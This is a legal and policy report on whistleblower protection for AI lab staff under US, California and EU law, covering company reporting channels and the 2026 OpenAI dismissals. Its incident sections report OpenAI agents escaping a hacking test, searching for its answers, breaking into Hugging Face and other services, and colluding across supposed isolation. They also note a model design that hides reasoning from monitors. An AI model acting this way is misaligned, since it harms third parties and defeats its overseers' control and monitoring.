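No federal statute yet gives private-sector AI workers general protection when they report a dangerous model. They have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, mostly to deal with financial fraud.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. If Meta misled its investors about the safety of a model, a Meta engineer could report the deception under this law, but reporting only that the model was dangerous would not be enough.

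The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger remedies, including double back pay, to people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an employee who had told only his employer could not use the act's protection against retaliation. The act also covers privately held companies. The OpenAI insiders who complained to the SEC in July 2024 relied on rules made under the act.

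A third provision, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives a person immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. She can show a lawyer the test log that her employer calls a trade secret for that purpose. The immunity doesn't protect her job, and it doesn't apply if she sends the log to a journalist or suspects no violation.

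### Going public in the European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive (2019/1937) protects people, including contractors, who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. From August 2026, this protection extends to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, for staff whose contracts fall under EU law, according to Kodama and Chen's guide for lab staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). This leaves out Google DeepMind's staff in London, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

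A worker may report to an authority without telling her employer first. According to Ganz and Koch, the authority must acknowledge her report within seven days and give her substantive feedback within three months. The directive also protects her if she goes public after reporting to an authority that then took no appropriate action in time. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

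The directive covers breaches of law and not dangers as such, but this limit matters less in Europe than in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks, so a company that ignores a dangerous test result may well be violating the Act.

The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, has an online tool for whistleblowers. The tool was already open in January 2026, months before the directive began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco could also use it, but the directive would probably not protect her because her contract is American.

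She might have a weaker safeguard in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, pledged not to retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Those risks include harmful manipulation and cyberattacks, whether or not a human directs the model. Meta did not sign. But an employee may not be able to sue a company for breaking a pledge it made to a regulator.

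### Six recipients compared

The table shows what legal protection an insider has when she discloses to each recipient, assuming her information is accurate and her belief about what it shows is reasonable.

| Recipient | California | US federal law | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or board | Protected for violations, and for catastrophic dangers if she is a covered employee | Protected for reports of fraud at listed companies | Protected for breaches of the AI Act |
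| Regulator or prosecutor | As above, though a report of a danger must go to the Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected for securities violations | Protected, including reports to the AI Office |
| Legislator | Unclear, but safer if the legislator is holding an inquiry | Protected for reports of fraud at listed companies | Probably treated as going public |
| Her own lawyer | Not a listed recipient | Trade-secret immunity if she suspects a violation | Depends on national rules |
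| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Probably treated as going public |
| Journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected on the conditions above |

A manager or board member can correct a mistake fastest, but the company will know who complained unless the employee uses the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide.

A **regulator or prosecutor** is usually the safest outside recipient, though not always an effective one. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Under SB 53, companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but a covered employee who reports a danger there has no protection unless she also reports a violation.

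A **legislator** can hold hearings and change the law. However, SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. A covered employee can sometimes reach legislators indirectly without losing her protection, because the Attorney General may pass her report on to the state legislature or the federal government.

A **lawyer** can explain which of these rules apply before the insider relies on them. Kodama and Chen recommend consulting a lawyer before using even an internal channel, and note that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations. The insider needs her own lawyer, because the company's lawyers owe their duty to the company.

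California's lists of recipients include neither outside evaluators nor journalists. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting to the listed recipients, but it may still use one to stop her from talking to the press. The Bloomberg Government article overstates the ban when it describes SB 53 as banning agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly.

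### One test result sent to four recipients

Suppose a tester at a large frontier developer in San Francisco finds that a new model gives novices expert-level help in making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people. The company releases the model and publishes a report claiming the model passed the test. Her job is to assess such risks, so she is a covered employee. She removes the dangerous steps from the test log and sends the log and the published report to one of four people.

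If she sends it to the **Attorney General**, she has two grounds for protection, because she is reporting both a catastrophic danger and a false statement about one. The company may not fire her for the report or enforce a contract that forbids it. She also has immunity under trade-secret law because she suspects a violation.

If she sends the log to a **US senator's aide**, her protection is uncertain. She would have the same protection against dismissal if a court read "federal authority" to include Congress. Otherwise she would have to argue that the senator's office is a government agency under Section 1102.5, or that it was conducting an inquiry. Her lawyer would probably tell her to send the log to the Attorney General first.

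If she sends it to an **outside evaluator**, the company can probably fire her for breaching confidentiality. If the company has hired that evaluator to test this model and allows staff to share results with it, she may not have breached anything. The evaluator may understand the log better than anyone in the Attorney General's office, but this does not affect her legal position.

If she sends it to a **journalist**, no statute clearly protects her, and the company can fire her and perhaps sue her. Any earlier report to the Attorney General would remain protected, but the company could argue that it fired her for talking to the press and not for that report.

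Small changes to the facts can change who is protected and whom they can tell. If the company had published nothing false and broken no other duty, the tester could still report the danger to the Attorney General, but a colleague on an unrelated team could not rely on the same protection. A tester on a German contract could report a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, and could also go to the journalist at once if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent.

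### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), would remove some of these differences. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office said that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements deter staff from making disclosures to the federal government, including Congress.

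The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let a foreign government steal a model, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. LegisLetter's summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own boss as recipients, and reinstatement and double back pay as remedies. No contract could waive these rights.

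Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. It would clearly help the tester who wrote to a senator's aide, but not the one who wrote to a journalist.

The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups wrote to the chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce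 it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### A possible federal override

Congress could also take away some of the protections California has given. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies that month to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states. But Congress can override state laws by statute, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

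*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft of one such statute, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Its authors later split it into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal safety duties for the largest developers. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, said the legislation would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her co-author, Jay Obernolte, also sponsors the House version of the whistleblower bill, so he evidently doesn't see the two aims as opposed.

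By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

An override would probably affect reports of violations and reports of dangers differently. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal as well as state law, so if Congress replaced California's safety duties with federal ones, Californian employees could still report a company for breaking the new duties. But only SB 53 protects employees who report a danger. If the override removed that protection and Congress hadn't passed Grassley's bill, the tester could be left unprotected whenever she couldn't point to a broken law.

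### Sixteen anonymous cases

Many insiders have gone to the press, where American law protects them least. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, tracked 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes the sixteen it classes as AI safety cases, and in most of them the press was the main route to the public. By AIWI's count, they outnumber all the named cases it had documented in nearly a decade.

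Seven of the sixteen concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that it had cut safety evaluations from months to days. More than thirty current and former xAI workers told *Business Insider* about users asking its chatbot Grok for sexual images of children. Grok had produced them in some cases. xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the American centre that collects reports of such material. Failing to report it can break federal law, so an employee who told the police might well have been protected, but one who told a reporter had no clear protection.

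An anonymous Meta employee was the source for an August 2025 Reuters story about an internal policy that let chatbots engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. AIWI also credits the story with prompting a letter to AI companies from 44 state attorneys general and a Senate investigation. Some of AIWI's other impact claims are harder to assess. French police raided xAI's offices days after a *Washington Post* story, but the timing doesn't show that the story caused the raid.

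The sixteen cases are not a fair sample of whistleblowing. AIWI chose them, and some of the sources were Pentagon officials or named critics of OpenAI rather than company insiders. One case is about slow progress on data centres, which has little to do with safety. The selection also over-represents disclosures to the press, because a confidential report to a regulator leaves no newspaper story for AIWI to find. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised figures every year on reports from covered employees, which should give a first idea of how many report through official channels.

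Anonymity also protects people who leak less than it seems to. A source told The Information that OpenAI had built a custom version of ChatGPT to find leakers. Its security team gave the tool news articles and access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents to identify who had seen the leaked information.

### Should the law protect reports to evaluators and journalists?

Ganz and Koch want the law to protect outside evaluators and their staff, who are often among the first to see a dangerous result. A company can respond to an unwelcome finding by cancelling the evaluator's contract, and neither SB 53 nor Section 1102.5 gives the evaluator any remedy. Evaluators can also confirm what insiders say. AIWI says that METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, supported the claim that OpenAI had cut its testing time.

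The main objection is that secrets could leak. An evaluator may work for several competing developers, and each additional person who may lawfully receive a test log might pass it on. An evaluator also can't order a company to withdraw a model. These are good reasons to place conditions on disclosures to evaluators, such as covering only evaluators that have accepted a duty of confidentiality. They are weaker reasons to leave an evaluator's own staff unprotected when they report to the Attorney General, who already receives such secrets from employees.

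Whether the law should protect disclosures to the press is harder to decide. Supporters can point to the Meta story, in which a newspaper report led the company to change a policy that may not have broken any law. A regulator with no power over lawful conduct might have done nothing about a complaint. But a journalist may not recognise which line of a biological test log is dangerous, and nobody can take back a secret once it is published. A broad right to go to the press would also put trade secrets at risk, which is why Bullock and Arnold approve of the federal bill's limits.

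Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure when a danger is grave or urgent, or when nobody has dealt with persistent wrongdoing. They still do not recommend such protection for American law, because they consider it unprecedented there. That claim is too strong, at least for government workers, since in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a federal air marshal who had lost his job for telling a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights.

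The European conditions seem a better model than a general right to go to the press or no right at all. They give an authority the first chance to act unless time is short or the authority is unlikely to help. A company that responds properly to a report has little to fear from them. An American version could also require insiders to withhold any detail that would help someone carry out an attack.

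## Company reporting channels and what companies disclose themselves

Most insiders tell their employer first. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 75% of successful SEC cases came from people who had first reported internally, as did 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups, so comparing them is only suggestive, but if they described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. A gap in that direction isn't surprising, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

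### An internal report from start to finish

Suppose the tester in the earlier example, whose company falsely claimed that its model had passed a pathogen test, decides to report the false claim internally. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a reasonable way to do so anonymously. She needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The company must also tell covered employees about their rights, for example through a yearly written notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025).

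An OpenAI employee could report a concern through the Integrity Line, which the company's compliance team manages. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI says that it cannot use metadata to identify anonymous reporters and that it will send them any questions through the same line. Her managers may still guess who she is if only three people ran the test she describes. She could leave out details that only those three would know, but OpenAI warns that it might be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

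SB 53 does not require an independent investigator. When an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and then usually assigns the case to its compliance, employee relations or security staff. They collect documents, interview the people involved and take their findings to a manager, who helps decide the outcome and any discipline. AIWI complains in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI gives no details on how independent the compliance team is from the legal department, human resources and senior executives.

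OpenAI treats what it calls AI safety concerns differently. The compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation. The tester would do well to report both that the model is dangerous and that the company lied about the test. If she reports only the danger, the team may find that senior managers knew about the failed test, chose to release the model anyway and were entitled to make that choice. If she also reports that the company lied, she is alleging a breach of SB 53, which counts as misconduct and should lead to an investigation.

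At Anthropic, suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, go to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. This stops the officer from handling complaints about himself, but both recipients are senior managers. At least two companies told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval, according to its survey *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). These answers are self-reported and aren't evidence that anyone has used those powers.

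SB 53 entitles the tester to monthly updates on the investigation's progress and on any action the company has taken. OpenAI publicly promises less. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, and it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases. OpenAI tells people who raise safety concerns when the review has ended, but it doesn't commit to telling them anything before then. AIWI acknowledges that the company may do more in practice.

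SB 53 also requires a large developer to give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports and its responses, except for any officer or director the reporter has accused. A complaint should therefore reach the board even if every manager dislikes it. But if the tester files her report just after a summary goes out, the directors might not hear of it for almost three months, and people may have been using the model for most of that time. OpenAI can take a safety concern to its board's Safety and Security Committee sooner if its compliance team decides to.

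Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policy gives an employee an internal appeal. OpenAI warns that some employees will be dissatisfied, because people can disagree about safety in good faith. AIWI criticises the lack of a direct route to the board committee. This seems a serious omission, since the executives an employee disagrees with may be the ones who decide whether her concern goes further. In practice, she can appeal to a regulator, which she may contact at any stage without telling OpenAI.

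### The published policies compared

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. The publication Transformer criticised that version for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The current version, dated January 2026, gives the compliance team the main role in handling reports.

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They may report dangers that break no law, and they may contact outside authorities, including Congress, although it is uncertain whether SB 53 protects reports to Congress. However, AIWI points out that company policies don't usually create rights an employee can enforce in court. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct that colleagues should report, and its policy recognises a limited right to go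 public only in the appendix for EU countries.

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy, which covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. It had not published its policies on unlawful acts and other misconduct. The choice of the RSP is a little odd because Anthropic uses a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, according to its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026). The published policy therefore covers Anthropic's voluntary promises but not the framework that it could be illegal to break.

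A channel for reporting breaches of a company's own promises also covers less when the company weakens those promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a recommendation that Anthropic reverse the changes it made to its pause commitments in the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the changed commitments, an employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused may have no breach to report.

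As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies. According to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), DeepMind staff come under the code of conduct of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's own code mentions a whistleblowing policy. xAI said in the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that it keeps its policy private because the policy applies only to xAI employees. That isn't a good reason, because researchers deciding whether to join xAI and people its models might harm also have an interest in the policy.

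The table compares the five companies. The outside reporting scores, out of 10, come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and measure how clearly each company explained employees' right to report externally. They predate OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's publication.

| Company | Who may report | Subjects | Outside recipients | Regular use figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
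| OpenAI | Staff, contractors and other service providers, with more groups in the EU | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Any competent authority, including Congress (score 10) | None |
| Anthropic | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Breaches of the RSP, with unpublished policies for the rest | Score 10 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Employees, under Alphabet's code | Full policy unpublished | Score 10 | None |
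| Meta | Full policy unpublished, but it has an integrity line | Full policy unpublished | Score 5 | None |
| xAI | xAI employees | Policy unpublished | Score 3 | None |

Google had the highest overall average in that analysis, 4.9, just ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0, and none of the five reached half marks. A company can evidently write a comparatively good policy without publishing it.

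Data on how often employees use these channels would show whether they trust them. AIWI suggests publishing the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often people who report suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, since a company that received none might have no problems or might have frightened its staff out of reporting. Anthropic has informally shared some usage information with the outside evaluator METR during a review, and it has promised to monitor its system, but it has not committed to publishing the results.

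A company's conduct can also undermine its policy. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Transformer reported that after Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, published a book critical of the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

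### Reports to governments and the public

Companies also publish information about their models even when no one has complained. The usual document is a system card, which is released with a new model and describes its abilities, known limitations and safety test results. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks it can safely continue developing and releasing its models. It shares these reports with its board and lets outside reviewers examine them.

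California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish a summary of a new model's features and risks before releasing it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to let independent evaluators test new frontier models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release and, where security allows, access to versions of the model with few safeguards.

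Incident reports mostly go to governments. Under the Code, companies have two days to tell the European AI Office about serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California's fifteen-day deadline, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, normally applies when someone is hurt, a catastrophic risk materialises or a model deceptively subverts its developer's controls. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to tell California or the public.

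### OpenAI's three incidents

OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some idea of what happens when a company largely decides for itself when to tell the public.

In July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company later dated the attack to 9–13 July. *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn't Just Hack Hugging Face* (Gil, 2026) reports that OpenAI took responsibility several days after the announcement. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and searched for the test's answers.

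OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, says the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If that date is right, the victim disclosed first because OpenAI didn't know what its own models had done. A better whistleblowing policy would not have helped, since apparently nobody inside OpenAI knew enough to blow the whistle. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services, which it did not name. The next day, the cloud company Modal confirmed that the agents had used an application belonging to one of its customers.

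The German case looks worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it. An employee in California who told the site's owners during those months would have had no clear legal protection, because the law does not list victims among the recipients of protected disclosures.

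The Australian case became public around the beginning of October, when OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". In one incident, its agents had targeted the Australian government for the second time. This time OpenAI told the public itself, but Nolan doesn't report when the company learned of the incident, so it is hard to judge how prompt the disclosure was.

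A company can have good reasons to delay disclosing an incident. It needs to confirm that its model was responsible, and the victim may need time to fix the vulnerability before other attackers hear about it. These reasons can justify a delay of days or perhaps weeks, but not months of silence once the victim is safe. They hardly ever justify failing to tell the victim. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents.

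### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days. Both published reports on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own. METR studied how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

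METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is evidence that an outside evaluator can publish facts that embarrass the company that gave it access. But critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and access. METR had six days, much less than the twenty business days that the European Code recommends for testing a new model, although reconstructing one incident is a different job. In that time, an investigator has to choose which records to read and may not get a second look if the first raises new questions.

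The two nonprofits later returned for a pilot in which their researchers worked inside OpenAI to assess its safety systems. OpenAI announced the pilot on 22 October, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in *Hindustan Times*.

### The promises of September 2026

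In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that shows its auditor too little faces no legal penalty under it.

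Anthropic acted first, announcing a deal in mid-October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures, which the company thinks are too likely to leak.

OpenAI was slower to make written commitments. On 9 October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Two weeks later it could cite the pilot, but a spokeswoman was still promising to announce ongoing collaborations "imminently". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three dismissed researchers urging the company not to use their firing as a "pretext for stepping away from those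 partnerships".

OpenAI has also shown some willingness to accept legally required audits. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that the company backed a California bill on independent auditing, though only at the last moment. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped push OpenAI towards working with legislators.

### Who decides what the public learns

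The companies argue that they need to control what information gets out. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they feared for their trade secrets. The same worry applies to evaluators such as METR, which now has access to competing developers. A company that expects leaks may also give evaluators less access or stop its staff from writing down their doubts.

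Critics reply that the company then decides what the public learns about its own failures. It can choose the evaluator, limit the visit to six days, rule some subjects out and edit the findings. It can also go back on its commitments, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cited this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

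The critics are right about the German wiki, since OpenAI could have announced the hijacking without revealing how its models work. The companies have a better case for withholding technical details, but withholding them too broadly can hide a danger. The dismissed researchers had warned OpenAI that some possible new architectures could make its models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who isn't allowed to learn anything about architectures may be unable to check such a warning.

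An evaluator can test a model without knowing its whole design. Anthropic or OpenAI could let METR test whether a new model's written reasoning still shows what the model is doing, and publish the answer without revealing the design. If the company removes a passage from the report, the evaluator should at least be free to say so and to describe roughly what the passage was about. METR told readers about the redactions in OpenAI's pilot, but somebody other than OpenAI, probably a regulator, should be able to read the missing parts and decide whether they needed to stay secret.

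## Telling retaliation from discipline: the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said it was punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. Both could be true, since an employee who criticises her employer may also have broken its rules. To decide whether a dismissal is retaliation, a court must determine why the company dismissed the employee and whether it would have done the same to someone who had kept quiet.

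### From the leak inquiry to the California lawsuit

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, and researchers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the story "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak.

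According to the *Wall Street Journal* investigation in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Some of them had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

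The *Journal* broke the news on 1 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to the same day. In its first statement, quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers.

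On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied wrongdoing and urged the company to honour its promises to outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable and let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. The company said it was committed to outside assessment and agreed with the researchers about monitoring, but that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", which it did not describe. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once.

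Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They sent 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified the dismissals. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

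L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigation and admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). None of these claims concerns retaliation, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI.

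### The two accounts

| Issue | OpenAI | The researchers | Not independently verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety organisations | The three mishandled sensitive information. Staff did not have approval to use Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the firings | Korbak's job included talking to METR. Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | What they sent, and what their permission covered |
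| The executive's email | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason for firing her. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately | What she opened, and whether OpenAI objects to something else she did |
| The leak to The Information | OpenAI investigated it, but its 9 October statement does not accuse the three of being the source | All three deny it, as does Greenblatt | Who the source was |
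| The "breach of trust" | It goes beyond what the researchers described in their letter | They never received a written explanation | What the breach was |

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he answered that "talking to METR was my job". This is a good answer if OpenAI objected to the contact itself, but a weaker one if he told METR something he had no permission to share. His conversations with Greenblatt also had a legitimate purpose, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack.

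Balesni's case may depend on a single document. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Balesni and others at OpenAI then wrote a similar one. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Someone who could read that version and the terms of the permission could probably tell whether he is right.

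The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. A leaker would want them, but so would anyone who worries about losing a phone, and Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The deletion also removed messages that might have cleared the researchers.

Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and never removed it, although she asked it to. Her phone's mail app mixed that inbox with her own. If OpenAI had no problem with her access, it is unclear why it would cite that access as a reason for firing her, unless it objected to what she did with the email.

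OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That reasonably explains why it has told the public little, but not why the researchers themselves would have received no written reasons. Balesni has invited the company to write to them directly.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), which the head of AIWI wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues against taking OpenAI's word, partly because the company disclosed some of its agents' attacks only after others had found them. OpenAI's record is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it reveals little about what the three dismissed employees did. The employees also have jobs and reputations to defend, so their denials need checking too.

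### How an employee proves retaliation

Section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code divides the burden of proof between employee and employer. The employee must show it is more likely than not that protected activity, such as reporting a violation to her manager, was a contributing factor in her dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. If she succeeds, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence (a higher standard, meaning highly probable) that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 uses the same test for the employees it covers.

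In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that this test governs whistleblower claims under Section 1102.5. Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong tint so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. Lower courts had required employees like him to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, but the Supreme Court held that they don't have to.

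The US Supreme Court reached a similar result under federal law in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank's investors and said its traders had pressed him to slant it. The court held unanimously that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must show that his report contributed to his dismissal, but need not show that the employer acted with "retaliatory intent". *Murray* doesn't govern claims under California law, but the federal test divides the burden of proof in the same way as California's.

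For example, suppose a manager is angry about an engineer's report and then discovers that the engineer used an unapproved messaging app. If the company normally just warns people for using the app, it will struggle to prove that it would have fired her anyway. If it has fired everyone else who used the app, it will probably win, even if the manager was glad to see her go.

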